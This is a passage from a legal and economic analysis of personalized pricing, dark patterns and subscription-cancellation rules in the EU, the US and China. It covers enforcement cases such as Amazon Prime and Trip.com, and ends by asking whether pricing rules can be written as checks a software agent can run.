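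In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and two colleagues argue that the Commission should be able to update the whole blacklist. Under the draft, it could change only the digital part, although unfair practices also appear in physical shops. An update that bans a trick on websites might then not cover the same trick in a shop with electronic price tags or a sales robot.

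CCIA raises the opposite concern, that a blacklist can prohibit useful designs. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) quotes the association's response to the proposal, which warns that a ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider could cover reminders to turn on two-step login or check a security warning. An agent that only counts prompts would treat a security reminder and a sales pitch alike. Lawmakers could fix this with an exception for prompts that protect the user, but someone would have to decide which prompts qualify.

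The sharpest disagreement is over the new definition of vulnerability. CCIA calls it "vague, dynamic, and subjective" and objects that it could include addictions and financial distress. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how people respond to pressure, and that companies can infer these states from people's behavior.

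The new wording is broader than the old list, but it still requires a circumstance grave enough to impair judgment. It might not cover someone who is tired, or the inattentive subscribers whom Einav and colleagues studied. Yet an agent can profit from both without knowing anything about their age, health or finances.

CCIA also warns that companies would have to monitor customers and process sensitive data to find out who is vulnerable. Article 13 of the proposal largely resolves this for personalized prices, because it does not oblige traders to process extra data for that purpose. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this also makes the ban narrower than it first appears. The objection is stronger for other sales practices, where CCIA says companies would be responsible for vulnerabilities they could reasonably foresee. A company whose agent already predicts which customers will give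 up on canceling would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the effect on them.

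## What does US law forbid, and how has it been enforced?

No US federal law bans personalized prices or dark patterns in general. The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and on a narrower law about online subscriptions. Several states and cities have banned personalized prices, at least in some shops. But companies have paid the largest sums for signing people up without clear consent, charging them for things they didn't mean to buy, or making it hard to cancel.

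### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 contains two separate tests, and a practice that fails either one is illegal. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" about something material, meaning likely to affect their decision. Leaving out important information can also be deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone, so a company can't excuse a false "almost sold out" notice by saying its agent found it by trial and error. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, much as EU courts do.

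The unfairness test has three parts, which the six cancellation screens can illustrate. They led 200 customers to pay for another €10 month.

The first part of the test requires that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. A company with millions of subscribers could therefore cause substantial injury even if nobody lost more than €10. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires significant harm.

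The second part is whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury. The company would reply that customers only had to keep clicking to cancel. That is a fair answer if every screen has a clear button to continue, but not if one screen looks like confirmation that the subscription has ended.

Finally, the benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury. A screen that offers a cheaper plan might help some people, but the company could make that offer without the other five screens.

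The unfairness test comes closer than EU law to the economists' question of who gains and who loses, because it weighs injury against benefits. In market A, the company could cite the five extra sales as a benefit. In market B, two customers each pay $60 more, and the company has no extra sales to cite. In both cases, a court would need to know what the company would have charged without the data.

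### Subscriptions and dark patterns

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) covers online sales in which the company treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. The company must clearly disclose all material terms before it takes payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

ROSCA doesn't define "simple". In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that canceling must be at least as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required procedural step. ROSCA still applies, so the FTC has to argue in each case that a cancellation process was not simple.

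The FTC can also seek a fine for a first violation of ROSCA, which it generally can't do under Section 5 alone. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual way of making companies repay customers under Section 5, though a slower way remains and companies can agree to refunds in a settlement. The FTC therefore currently has weaker remedies against a company whose agent conceals a personalized price than against one whose agent conceals a renewal.

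California's privacy law is one of the few American statutes to define a dark pattern. It defines one as a user interface designed or manipulated with "the substantial effect of subverting or ...". If a company uses a dark pattern to get someone's agreement to share their data, the agreement doesn't count as consent. Under the state's regulations, an interface can be a dark pattern even if the company did not intend it to be.

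The regulations also require symmetry, so choosing more privacy must not take longer than choosing less. In March 2025, California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500 for several violations, including a cookie tool that required two steps to refuse tracking but one to accept it. The agency could show this asymmetry by counting steps, without estimating how many people the tool had misled. The symmetry rule covers privacy choices but not purchases.

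### The FTC's proposal on personalized prices

On 19 August 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy about how Section 5 applies to personalized prices. It defines these as prices that a company sets by using personal data to estimate what each customer would pay. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson acknowledged in the announcement that the agency has no power to ban them in all circumstances, so the draft focuses on disclosure.

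According to the FTC, shoppers reasonably assume that the price on a shelf or product page is the one anyone else would see at the same place and time. If a company personalizes the price without telling them, they don't know to compare shops or use a private browsing window. The omission is therefore likely to be deceptive. It may also be unfair, because a higher price can be a substantial injury that customers can't avoid if they don't know about it. On the third part of the unfairness test, the FTC argues that personalized prices can bring the same benefits without secrecy.

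That last step doesn't always hold. In Su and Li's model, customers resent paying more than others, so a seller may give up personalized prices. If disclosure makes a seller return to one high price, people who could afford only the lower personalized price will go without.

The FTC would expect companies to disclose that a price is personalized, the basis for it, and the types of data behind it. Telling customers that they have a "specially selected" price would not be enough. Under the draft, the FTC would probably accept a clear, accurate notice that the price reflects the customer's willingness to pay, as estimated from their previous purchases from the same retailer through the same account.

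EU law requires only the first of these disclosures, and neither the EU notice nor the American one would tell customers what other people pay. The American notice might still protect customers indirectly, because a company may drop personalized prices rather than tell customers that it charges what it thinks they will pay.

The FTC gives seven examples of prices that would raise concerns without adequate disclosure:

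- A food delivery company charges more to people who seem unable or unlikely to leave home.
- A grocery chain charges a delivery customer more for milk because several children live in the household.
- A hotel charges more to someone it believes is traveling to a funeral.
- A ride-share company charges more to people who have no competitor's app on their phone.
- A ride-share company charges more for a trip to a medical facility when data suggest a life-threatening emergency.
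- A retailer charges a recent crime victim more for a home-security camera.
- A retailer's website charges more to someone who is already in its store or parking lot.

None of these prices depends on the customer's income. Most target people who urgently need something or have few alternatives, and disclosure helps them least. A notice about personalized pricing is little help to someone on the way to a hospital. The FTC could argue that the injury is unavoidable even when the company discloses the practice, but in a footnote it declines to say whether a fully disclosed personalized price can be unfair.

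Consumer advocates want the FTC to go further. EPIC, a privacy organization, and several consumer groups have urged it to treat surveillance pricing as an unfair practice in itself. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* calls for limiting harmful uses of data and giving consumers meaningful control over how companies use their information to set prices. The National Retail Federation stressed that its members want to keep offering loyalty rewards, according to PBS's *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*.

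Businesses also have reason to find the draft vague. The duty to disclose applies where consumers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price. They clearly expect this for milk on a supermarket shelf, and the FTC accepts that they expect individual prices for insurance. It is less clear what they expect from a subscription site that has sent its customers individual offers for years. Fewer people may expect uniform prices once they know that personalized ones are common, so the duty could shrink as the practice spreads.

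The comment period ended on 25 September, after an extension reported in DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). No final policy statement had appeared by mid-November. Even a final statement would not be binding, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken an existing law.

### What the FTC knows about companies' prices

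According to the draft, nobody knows much about how widely companies use personalized prices. The FTC has tried twice to find out. In July 2024 it sent orders to eight companies that sell pricing tools or advice, including McKinsey, Accenture and the software firm Revionics. Its staff published initial findings in January 2025, just before the change of administration.

The staff reported that such tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, abandoned carts and mouse movements, and that the eight companies had at least 250 clients. In one hypothetical example, a shopper identified as a new parent sees more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results. This steers the shopper toward costlier products rather than personalizing the price. The findings are therefore good evidence of what the tools can do, but not of what shops charged.

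Ferguson, then a commissioner, opposed the release as premature. After he became chairman, he closed the public comment period more than two months early, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*. He later ended the study and said he would not publish the full findings.

On 28 October 2026, the FTC began a new study by ordering JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to describe the "inputs, tools and procedures" they use to set prices and, where relevant, gig workers' pay. The agency said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the previous study because it had questioned middlemen (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*).

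The new study is better designed to show what companies charge, because the FTC is questioning the companies that set the prices. They have 45 days to respond, so the first answers are due around mid-December, but a report could take much longer. The FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to provide information in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024. Such orders don't mean that the FTC suspects the recipients of breaking the law, because it can conduct these studies without a specific enforcement purpose.

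### State and city laws

States and cities have acted without waiting for this evidence. The laws and bills below differ in which sellers they cover and whether they require a notice or ban the practice.

| Law or bill | Status | What it makes unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| New York State disclosure act | In force since November 2025 | Using an algorithm and personal data to set a price without a notice |
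| Maryland | Enacted | Personalized prices at food retailers and delivery services |
| Connecticut | Enacted | A similar ban, plus personalized pricing without disclosure |
| New Jersey | Enacted | Surveillance pricing |
| Seattle | Signed in October 2026 | Surveillance pricing |
| New York City | Passed by the council in November 2026 | Using personal data to charge people different amounts for the same product |
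| New York State One Fair Price Act | Passed in June 2026; unsigned in mid-November | Using personal data to generate individual prices |

New York State's disclosure act requires the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1,000. The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the requirement violated free speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. The notice contains less information than the FTC's proposed disclosure would, because it omits which data the company used and why.

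Two law firms describe Maryland's law differently. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) calls it a ban on "dynamic pricing", while ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All* calls it a ban on using consumer data to set individualized prices. Dynamic pricing, in the usual sense, needs no personal data.

The One Fair Price Act would replace New York State's notice requirement with a ban on using personal data to set individual prices, or collecting, keeping or sharing it for that purpose. The data covered include "purchase history, browsing history, real-time location, income, or inferred household size". Companies could still change prices for everyone, but would have to explain the practice if prices change more than once a day.

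The New York City bill has a similar aim. The council passed it by 44 votes to 5, citing a whistleblower's allegation that a ride-share app charged people more when their phone battery was low. Many people suspect airlines, grocers and ride-share companies of using surveillance pricing, but there is little public evidence that they do (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*).

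#### Are personalized discounts allowed?

Most of these bans would be easy to avoid if they allowed every kind of discount. In market B, the seller could set a list price of $100 for everyone and send a $60 coupon to the eight customers who won't pay more than $40. Those eight would pay $40 and the other two would pay $100, just as they would under personalized pricing.

New York City's bill exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", including loyalty programs and discounts for students and veterans. The One Fair Price Act also exempts loyalty programs, coupons, subscribe-and-save deals and standard promotions for groups such as seniors. But Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) explains that discounts would have to meet uniform-availability requirements, and that a company that automatically applies a custom discount would have to tell the customer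 they are eligible. These conditions could prevent the coupon scheme if they require the company to give a customer who pays $100 the same access to the coupon.

Business groups object to the conditions. CCIA's *One Fair Price Act Trades Coalition Letter* (2026) asks lawmakers to exempt discounts and loyalty programs altogether, because companies run them in so many ways that any definition will exclude some legitimate ones. That is probably true, but a complete exemption would also allow the coupon scheme. A ban on all individual discounts, on the other hand, would stop sellers from selling to the five customers in market A who can't pay $100. Conditions on discounts are a reasonable compromise, though regulators will have to decide what "bona fide" means.

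#### Will the New York and California bills become law?

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the One Fair Price Act. Smalley reports that the bill was still unsigned on 13 November, and that supporters feared she would weaken it through amendments even if she signed it. The act would take effect 180 days after becoming law. A separate New York State bill, which would restrict surveillance pricing and electronic shelf labels at some grocery stores and pharmacies, passed the Senate but stalled in the Assembly. Its sponsor plans to try again, according to *New York grocery pricing bill faces renewed push after stalling in Assembly* (2026).

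California's bill had passed the state Assembly by June. It does not seem to have become law, since Smalley's November list of states with bans includes New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland but not California.

The penalties in the New York bills differ in how well they would deter a revenue-optimizing agent. The city bill would allow fines of up to $1,000 per violation. An agent that overcharges one customer in market B by $60 would lose money on average if the chance of a full fine were above 6%. The state bill would allow penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $20,000 for later ones, or the profit from the violation if that is greater. Only the attorney general could enforce it, because legislators removed a provision that would have let customers sue. The chance of getting caught may therefore matter more than the size of the penalty.

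### What have companies paid for?

The table lists eight prominent settlements since 2022. It excludes fines for unrelated conduct, such as the $275 million that Epic Games paid in a separate children's privacy case.

| Date | Company | Who acted | Main allegation | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Fareportal | New York State | False claims about how many tickets were left | $2.6 million |
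| 2022 | Target | California district attorneys | Different prices inside the store and in the parking lot | $5 million |
| November 2022 | Vonage | FTC | Obstacles to canceling | $100 million |
| December 2022 | Epic Games | FTC | Unwanted purchases in Fortnite | $245 million |
| September 2025 | Amazon | FTC | Prime sign-ups without clear consent; obstacles to canceling | $2.5 billion |
| December 2025 | Greystar | FTC and Colorado | Misleading advertised rents | $24 million |
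| December 2025 | Instacart | FTC | Misleading delivery offers and unwanted memberships | $60 million |
| April 2026 | StubHub | FTC | Misleading ticket prices | $10 million |

The payments total about $2.95 billion. Amazon's accounts for 85% of that and Target's for less than 0.2%.

Amazon's case closely resembles the six-screen example. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed people up for Prime without their informed consent and then made them go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon internally called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. The company agreed to refund $1.5 billion and pay a $1 billion fine. In Europe, it had promised two-click cancellation in 2022 without paying anything. A fine on top of refunds matters a lot to a company that maximizes revenue, because with refunds alone it would at worst end up where it started.

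The Epic Games case shows that the unfairness test can apply to an interface even when nobody makes a false claim. The FTC alleged that confusing button positions led Fortnite players to buy items with a single accidental press, sometimes while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. It also alleged that Epic let children buy items without a parent's consent and locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

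Instacart's settlement did not concern the price differences between customers that a later section describes. Walmart's $100 million settlement with the FTC in February 2026 was about drivers' pay, not its use of pricing algorithms, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *FTC weighs rules on grocery delivery fees, pricing transparency* (2026).

### Has any US case penalized a personalized price?

No American regulator appears to have won a penalty for personalized pricing itself. The closest case is Target's settlement with California district attorneys, who alleged that the company showed lower prices to customers in the parking lot than to customers inside the store. But those prices depended on where customers stood, not on an estimate of what each would pay. The One Fair Price Act might still cover such conduct, because the bill counts real-time location as personal data. The settlement did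 not resolve whether a clear notice would have made the practice lawful.

Private plaintiffs have challenged prices based on group membership. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a California appeals court allowed a customer to sue over Tinder's higher prices for people aged 30 and over. It relied on the state's civil rights law, which bans arbitrary discrimination by businesses, and rejected the argument that older users' higher average incomes justified the difference. The court objected to the age-based pricing itself, whereas European authorities later accepted disclosure as sufficient. The court's reasoning does not extend easily to an agent that sets prices from browsing history.

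California may test an approach based on privacy law instead. In January 2026, the state's attorney general began asking retail, grocery and hotel companies how they use personal data to set prices. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) notes that the office is examining how the California Consumer Privacy Act applies to the practice. Under that law, companies may use personal data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it. A grocer that collected an address to deliver food might therefore break the law by using the address to estimate what the customer will pay, even if the resulting price is fair.

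## What does Chinese law forbid, and how has it been enforced?

China has regulated personalized prices through its privacy law since 2021, an approach that California's attorney general is only now exploring. China has since added consumer and platform rules that describe the forbidden practice more specifically. Yet Chinese regulators do not appear to have fined any company for charging consumers personalized prices.

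### The complaint about loyal customers

Chinese consumers complain that apps charge regular customers more than newcomers because they have data on them. They call the practice *dashuju shashu* (大数据杀熟), or "big data killing the familiar". In January 2024, a reporter used two accounts on a travel app to look up the same room at a resort hotel in Sanya at the same time. The gold member's account showed 2,910 yuan a night and the ordinary member's showed 2,699, according to the Chongqing Evening News's *黄金会员比普通会员贵211元 APP订酒店遭遇大数据杀熟* (2024). Customer service said that newly registered users got a discount, but the price breakdown didn't mention one.

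Charging regulars more makes economic sense for a seller. In Rhodes and Zhou's model, customers who strongly prefer one seller pay that seller higher prices, and regulars are likely to be among them. Wang adds that sellers usually know too little about new users to personalize prices for them.

But people also use the term for other things. In a survey by Beijing's consumer association, 61% of respondents associated it with different discounts for different users, 46% with prices that rise after repeated viewing, and 37% with different prices at the same moment. A price that rises between two visits may just be dynamic pricing. Surveys also measure suspicion better than prices. In 2025, a Fudan University team found that over 60% of online travel customers suspected they had been victims, according to *携程认了51亿罚单，但杀熟的算法还在替你定价* (听风译码, 2026), a commentary on the travel company Trip.com.

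### How the legal test changed

A tourism regulation of October 2020 banned travel sites from using customers' purchase records and preferences to set unfair terms. Four broader provisions followed.

| Provision | In force | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | November 2021 | "Unreasonable differential treatment" in prices or other terms, when a company makes automated decisions using personal data |
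| Algorithm provisions, Article 21 | 2022 | Using algorithms for such treatment, based on characteristics such as preferences or trading habits |
| Consumer regulations, Article 9 | 2024 | Different prices for the same product under equal trading conditions, without the consumer's knowledge |
| Platform pricing rules, Article 15 | 10 April 2026 | Breaching Article 9 by using data, algorithms or platform rules to set prices from willingness or ability to pay, preferences or habits |

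The two earlier provisions depend on the word "unreasonable" but don't define it. A seller could cite extra sales in its defense, as it could under the American unfairness test.

Compliance with the two later provisions depends on whether the consumer knew about the price difference. That is easier to determine, but it also means that a seller in market B could comply by telling the two customers who pay $100 that others pay less. The seller might still violate Article 24 of the privacy law, which requires fair results as well as transparency, so disclosure is a less certain defense in China than in the EU.

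Article 24 also requires companies that use personalized marketing to offer people an option that doesn't use their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. If an automated decision significantly affects someone's interests, they can demand an explanation and reject a decision made by software alone.

### The four elements of the 2026 test

The platform pricing rules cover online platforms and the merchants that sell on them. They also cover companies that sell through their own websites, according to PPC Land's *China mandates new rules targeting platform pricing and behavioral tracking compliance*. The rules would therefore apply to the subscription agent, although the EU's ban on deceptive design by platforms does not.

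Article 8 of the rules requires platforms to display prominently how they set different prices for customers with different trading conditions, and to explain what drives dynamic prices. In Cheng Lu's *China moves to rein in algorithmic pricing with new platform rules*, Cui Lili, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, warns that platforms could satisfy such duties without revealing what really affects the price. A customer would learn very little from a notice that "prices may vary by account."

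**The price rests on willingness or ability to pay, preferences or habits.** This element concerns the seller's reason for charging different prices. In 2000, Amazon offered a DVD to new customers for $22.74 and to existing ones for $26.24, then apologized and said it had been running a random test. Truly random prices would not meet this element. But a company that secretly ran such a test on Chinese consumers today could still breach Article 9 of the consumer regulations, which applies regardless of why the prices differ.

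**The goods or services are the same.** This condition excludes steering, in which a platform recommends products that match what a user seems willing to spend. Guo Ru, a product manager at a large internet company, says in Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) that platforms mostly exploit people this way. The algorithm provisions address steering by letting users turn off personalized recommendations.

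**The trading conditions are equal.** Under a 2023 competition regulation that applies only to dominant companies, differences in people's transaction data, preferences and habits do not make their trading conditions unequal. Such a company therefore cannot rely on those differences alone to justify charging a regular customer and a newcomer different prices. Unless Article 15 is read similarly, a company could use the same data to overcharge someone and to justify doing so. It is still hard to say which other differences count, and a later section covers whether a machine could decide.

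The last two elements are hard to apply to coupons. Guo expects platforms to show everyone the same listed price and give new users larger coupons than existing ones. Jiao Haitao (焦海涛, 2025), in *算法个性化定价的反垄断法立场与分析路径*, treats personalized discounts as equivalent to personalized prices, which fits the coupon scheme in market B. But a first-purchase coupon open to every newcomer is also an ordinary promotion. The Chinese news outlet Tide News has called for clearer criteria to separate ordinary promotions from personalized pricing.

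### Automatic renewal

The same rules address people who forget to cancel. Platforms must display automatic renewal as a conspicuous option and make it easy to cancel. Before every payment, they must remind the customer of the date, the amount and how to cancel. They must also announce any change in the charges.

A customer with a €10 monthly plan would therefore get twelve reminders a year. These should help if Einav and colleagues are right that inattention explains most of the revenue from unwanted subscriptions. But people can learn to ignore routine messages, and the confirmation requirement in the same study was a stronger remedy.

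An agent can easily follow the reminder rule, which specifies when to send a message and what it must contain. The requirement that cancellation be "convenient" is vaguer and, like the American requirement of a "simple" way to cancel, sets no maximum number of screens.

### Two cases in court

The best-known judgment is *Hu v. Ctrip* (2021). Ctrip is the Chinese brand of Trip.com. In July 2020, Hu, a Ctrip customer with a high membership tier, booked a lake-view room at a Hilton for nearly 2,900 yuan. At checkout, she found that the hotel's invoice listed the room at just under 1,400 yuan. A court in Zhejiang province ordered the company to refund the difference and pay her nearly 4,800 yuan in total.

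Sixth Tone says the case is often cited as China's first judicial recognition of data-based price discrimination. It is a weak precedent for the current test. Hu compared her price with the hotel's, not with what another Trip.com customer paid for the same room, so the comparison doesn't show that the company charged her more because of her data. She also booked more than a year before Article 24 took effect, so the case could not settle what "unreasonable differential treatment" means. The award was roughly three times the overcharge, which fits the triple compensation that Chinese consumer law allows for fraud.

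Another customer, surnamed Li, sued the ride-hailing company Didi under competition law and lost in the Supreme People's Court in November 2024. The court held that the differences in treatment he alleged were not substantial, and that he had not proved that Didi dominated its market. It added that he might still have a claim under consumer or e-commerce law.

Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2025), in *从消费者权到个人信息保护*, report that consumers also win such claims extremely rarely, despite the many laws on the subject. They add that companies have found new methods, such as keeping regular customers out of promotions.

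### What regulators have done so far

Regulators have mostly relied on warnings. Before the pricing rules took effect, they planned to have the main platforms check their own practices against each requirement, Huanqiu reported. In January 2026, Shanghai's internet regulator called in more than 20 platforms to discuss making their algorithms more transparent. Several, including the shopping app Pinduoduo, later announced measures to reduce price discrimination.

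On 8 April, two days before the rules took effect, three national agencies held a compliance meeting. They said some platforms had pricing problems and had to correct them immediately. *China prepares for new online platform price rules* (Zhang, 2026) lists undisclosed fees, false promotions and price fraud among the practices the agencies warned against, but does not list personalized prices.

The national market regulator's review of its main cases from the first half of 2026, as reported by the Beijing News, includes no administrative penalty for price discrimination against consumers. The largest penalties, almost 3.6 billion yuan in total, went to seven platforms that had let unlicensed food sellers operate. CMS's *China regulatory update* covers other platform cases from the period, none of them about personalized prices. A local authority may have issued a small fine without much publicity,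 but there is no sign of a major case.

The new rules also exempt a company from penalties if its violation was minor, it corrected the problem promptly and nobody suffered harm. This exemption makes sense for a mislabeled price. If an agent overcharges a million customers by a few yuan each, the company's eligibility depends largely on whether regulators judge the violation by one customer's loss or by the total.

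### The Trip.com decision

In the year's most important case about pricing software, China's State Administration for Market Regulation ordered Trip.com on 25 July 2026 to pay 5.2 billion yuan (about $770 million) for abusing its dominant position in online hotel booking. The company had held more than half of that market since 2020. According to Slaughter and May's *A costly trip*, the regulator examined algorithmic code and technical documents and analyzed more than 10,000 GB of data. The investigation took about six months.

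The regulator found two abuses. In one, Trip.com required its top tier of hotels to work with it exclusively. This requirement was not in the contracts, but managers told hotels they would lose their top-tier status if they appeared on other platforms, according to the Beijing News's *反垄断亮剑！携程被罚没51亿余元，首破“全网最低价”潜规则* (2026). More than 90% of these hotels complied.

Trip.com also demanded that other hotels give it the lowest price on the internet. Its software monitored rival platforms and automatically cut a hotel's price on Trip.com when it found a lower price elsewhere. Hotel managers said the tool never raised prices. One reported that it had cut a holiday rate from 480 yuan to 130, and another that it had changed prices seven or eight times in a day.

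Trip.com argued that these arrangements benefited consumers. The regulator replied that consumers' interests depend on more than short-term prices, and that the company had weakened competition from other platforms and taken away hotels' freedom to set prices.

The payment consisted of a fine of 3.52 billion yuan, equal to 7.5% of Trip.com's turnover in China in 2025, and 1.66 billion yuan in confiscated gains. The company also had to return 123 million yuan in deposits it had taken from hotels. In 2021, the regulator had fined the shopping platform Alibaba 4% of its turnover and the delivery platform Meituan 3%.

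The regulator fined Trip.com under the parts of competition law that ban exclusive dealing and unreasonable conditions, not the part on differential treatment, according to its notice, reproduced in Yicai's *滥用市场支配地位实施垄断行为 携程被罚没51.79亿元* (2026). It did not find that Trip.com had charged consumers personalized prices. Huxiu's summary of the commentary by 听风译码 nonetheless lists data-based price discrimination as a cause of the fine. Three days after the decision, Shanghai's consumer council said that fixing this problem was still the core task, and asked Trip.com to rebuild its pricing algorithms and make prices more transparent. In the commentary, 听风译码 complains that the company's 19 promised reforms addressed the issue only with a phrase about "algorithms for good".

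The Trip.com case nevertheless shows that a Chinese regulator can examine a company's pricing software and work out what it does. It also shows how hard it is to measure the harm. The regulator confiscated commissions on bookings where Trip.com had cut the hotel's price, but it confiscated nothing for the exclusive deals because it could not tell which bookings they had brought in. A regulator that wanted to confiscate the gains from personalized prices would have a similar problem working out what customers would have been charged without personalization.

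### Prevention or case-by-case analysis?

Wang wants the law to prevent harmful personalized prices because algorithms are black boxes, which makes gathering evidence afterward extremely hard. She considers competition law a poor tool because it applies mainly to dominant companies, while a small seller with enough data can also exploit its customers. She prefers consumer and privacy law, including limits on how much data companies collect. She also doubts that courts can weigh the economics of each case, and quotes the American judge Frank Easterbrook on judges' limited ability to evaluate endless data about competition.

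Jiao thinks competition authorities should examine each case, because a blanket ban would hurt people who can afford only a low price. In his example, five customers value a product at 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 yuan. At a single price of 8 yuan, the last two don't buy. If the seller charges each customer half a yuan less than their valuation, all five buy, though the first two pay more than 8 yuan. He adds that bad publicity restrains sellers, who usually blame a system error and stop once exposed.

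For dominant companies, Jiao suggests treating only the highest personalized prices as unlawful. An authority would estimate the single price the company would have charged without personalization, then add an allowance for the profit it loses on customers who now pay less. Any price above that total could be excessive. In market B, the single price is $40 and nobody pays less, so the two $100 prices would be excessive. In market A, the single price is $100 and nobody pays more, so the company could keep its personalized prices.

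Jiao's test distinguishes the harmful market from the harmless one, whereas Article 15 forbids secret personalized prices and allows disclosed ones in both. But the test depends on estimating a single price, and companies could dispute the estimate, as the ZipRecruiter case suggests. The Didi case also supports Wang's doubts about competition law, because the customer failed to prove dominance, which is the first step.

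The two scholars agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Jiao limits his argument to competition law and leaves consumer law to handle most questions of fairness to individual customers. Both scholars distinguish three levels of disclosure: that a price is personalized, which main factors determined it, and what other people pay.

Jiao also wants customers to be able to opt out of personalized pricing and receive a uniform price. That helps only if the uniform price is fair. A monopolist could make the option worthless by setting a high uniform price, which would push customers to accept personalization to avoid it. Ali and colleagues studied an all-or-nothing choice that a monopolist could also make worthless.

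Wang's approach removes the need to prove dominance or calculate anyone's loss, but somebody still has to discover the price difference. Article 15 applies only when consumers don't know about the difference, so the people it protects can't easily complain.

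## Can the rules on personalized prices be written as checks a machine can run?

Customers rarely see what other people pay, but an agent has a record of every price it sets. If someone wrote the law as a condition on the price, the agent could check each price before showing it. The rules of the EU, the US and China take four basic forms. In the table, $x$ is all the data the agent has about the customer, $z$ is the details of the transaction (such as the product, the time and the cost of delivery), and $p(x,z)$ is the price.

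| Form of rule | Condition on the agent | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the price is personalized | If any part of $x$ affects $p$, the screen shows a notice | EU consumer law, New York State, the FTC's draft |
| Do not use certain data | The banned parts of $x$ never affect $p$ | New Jersey, the One Fair Price Act |
| Charge the same price under equal conditions | $p(x,z)=p(x',z)$ for any two customers $x$ and $x'$ | China, unless the customer knows about the difference |
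| Do not cause harm by the price | $p(x,z)\le p_0(z)$, where $p_0$ is the price without personalization | The proposed Digital Fairness Act, for minors and vulnerable people |

The last condition is a simplification, because the Digital Fairness Act doesn't define harm as paying more than an impersonal price.

In market B, the seller's personalized prices are $100 for two customers and $40 for the other eight, and its best single price is $40. The personalized prices satisfy the disclosure rule if all ten customers see a notice. Whether they satisfy the data rule depends on how the agent told the customers apart, which nobody can tell from the prices. They fail the equal-price rule because 16 of the 45 pairs of customers pay different amounts. They fail the harm rule by $60 for each customer who pays $100, but only if the company admits that it would otherwise have charged $40.

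### The same payments with a coupon

The earlier coupon scheme, with a $100 list price and $60 coupons for eight customers, leads to the same payments. *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), from the American privacy think tank FPF, compares three state laws that would treat this scheme differently. The product in the table is a box of untaxed groceries from a delivery service that all three laws cover.

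| Rule | Prices of $100 and $40 | $100 list price and $60 coupons |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Unlawful for the two who pay $100 | Probably lawful as a promotional offer |
| Connecticut | Unlawful | Probably lawful if the seller prominently posts the discount and its terms |
| New Jersey | Unlawful | Unlawful unless the coupon is open to a broad group on public, uniform terms |
| FTC's draft | Needs a disclosure | Needs a disclosure |

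Maryland forbids using personal data to set a *higher* price, so whether a price breaks the law depends on which price counts as normal. The law calls this practice "dynamic pricing," which it defines as a personalized price based on personal data. New Jersey's ban applies whether the personalized price is higher or lower. The FTC's draft policy statement also treats the two alike because it covers individual discounts and coupons as well as prices, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026).

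An agent can avoid relying on the labels by running every check on the final price each customer pays. But requiring equal final prices would also forbid student discounts. To allow those, the agent also has to check who was eligible for the discount. This is easy if the company publishes its conditions, since the agent can confirm that everyone who meets them gets the lower price. The company could still choose conditions that pick out price-sensitive people, such as "customers who left a full cart for two days". New Jersey's requirement of a "broadly defined group" seems meant to prevent this, but an engineer would have to decide how broad the group must be.

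Sellers have another reason to prefer coupons. Capobianco (2021) reports that many consumers consider personalized pricing unfair but accept it more readily when it is offered as a discount.

Industry groups fear that rules covering discounts will lead sellers to drop the discounts. CCIA's *The FTC’s Personalized Pricing Disclosures Would Cost Consumers Their Discounts* (2026) uses the example of a hypothetical diner that has to print a warning about the analysis behind its senior discount. This is a poor example because the FTC's proposed duty applies where customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same, and nobody expects that when the menu lists a senior price. The objection applies better to discounts that customers don't know about, such as the $40 prices in market A, which let five more people buy. Faegre Drinker's *Different Shoppers, Different Prices* (2026) notes that the draft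 doesn't say where legitimate loyalty discounts end and exploitative personalization begins.

### Do price notices work?

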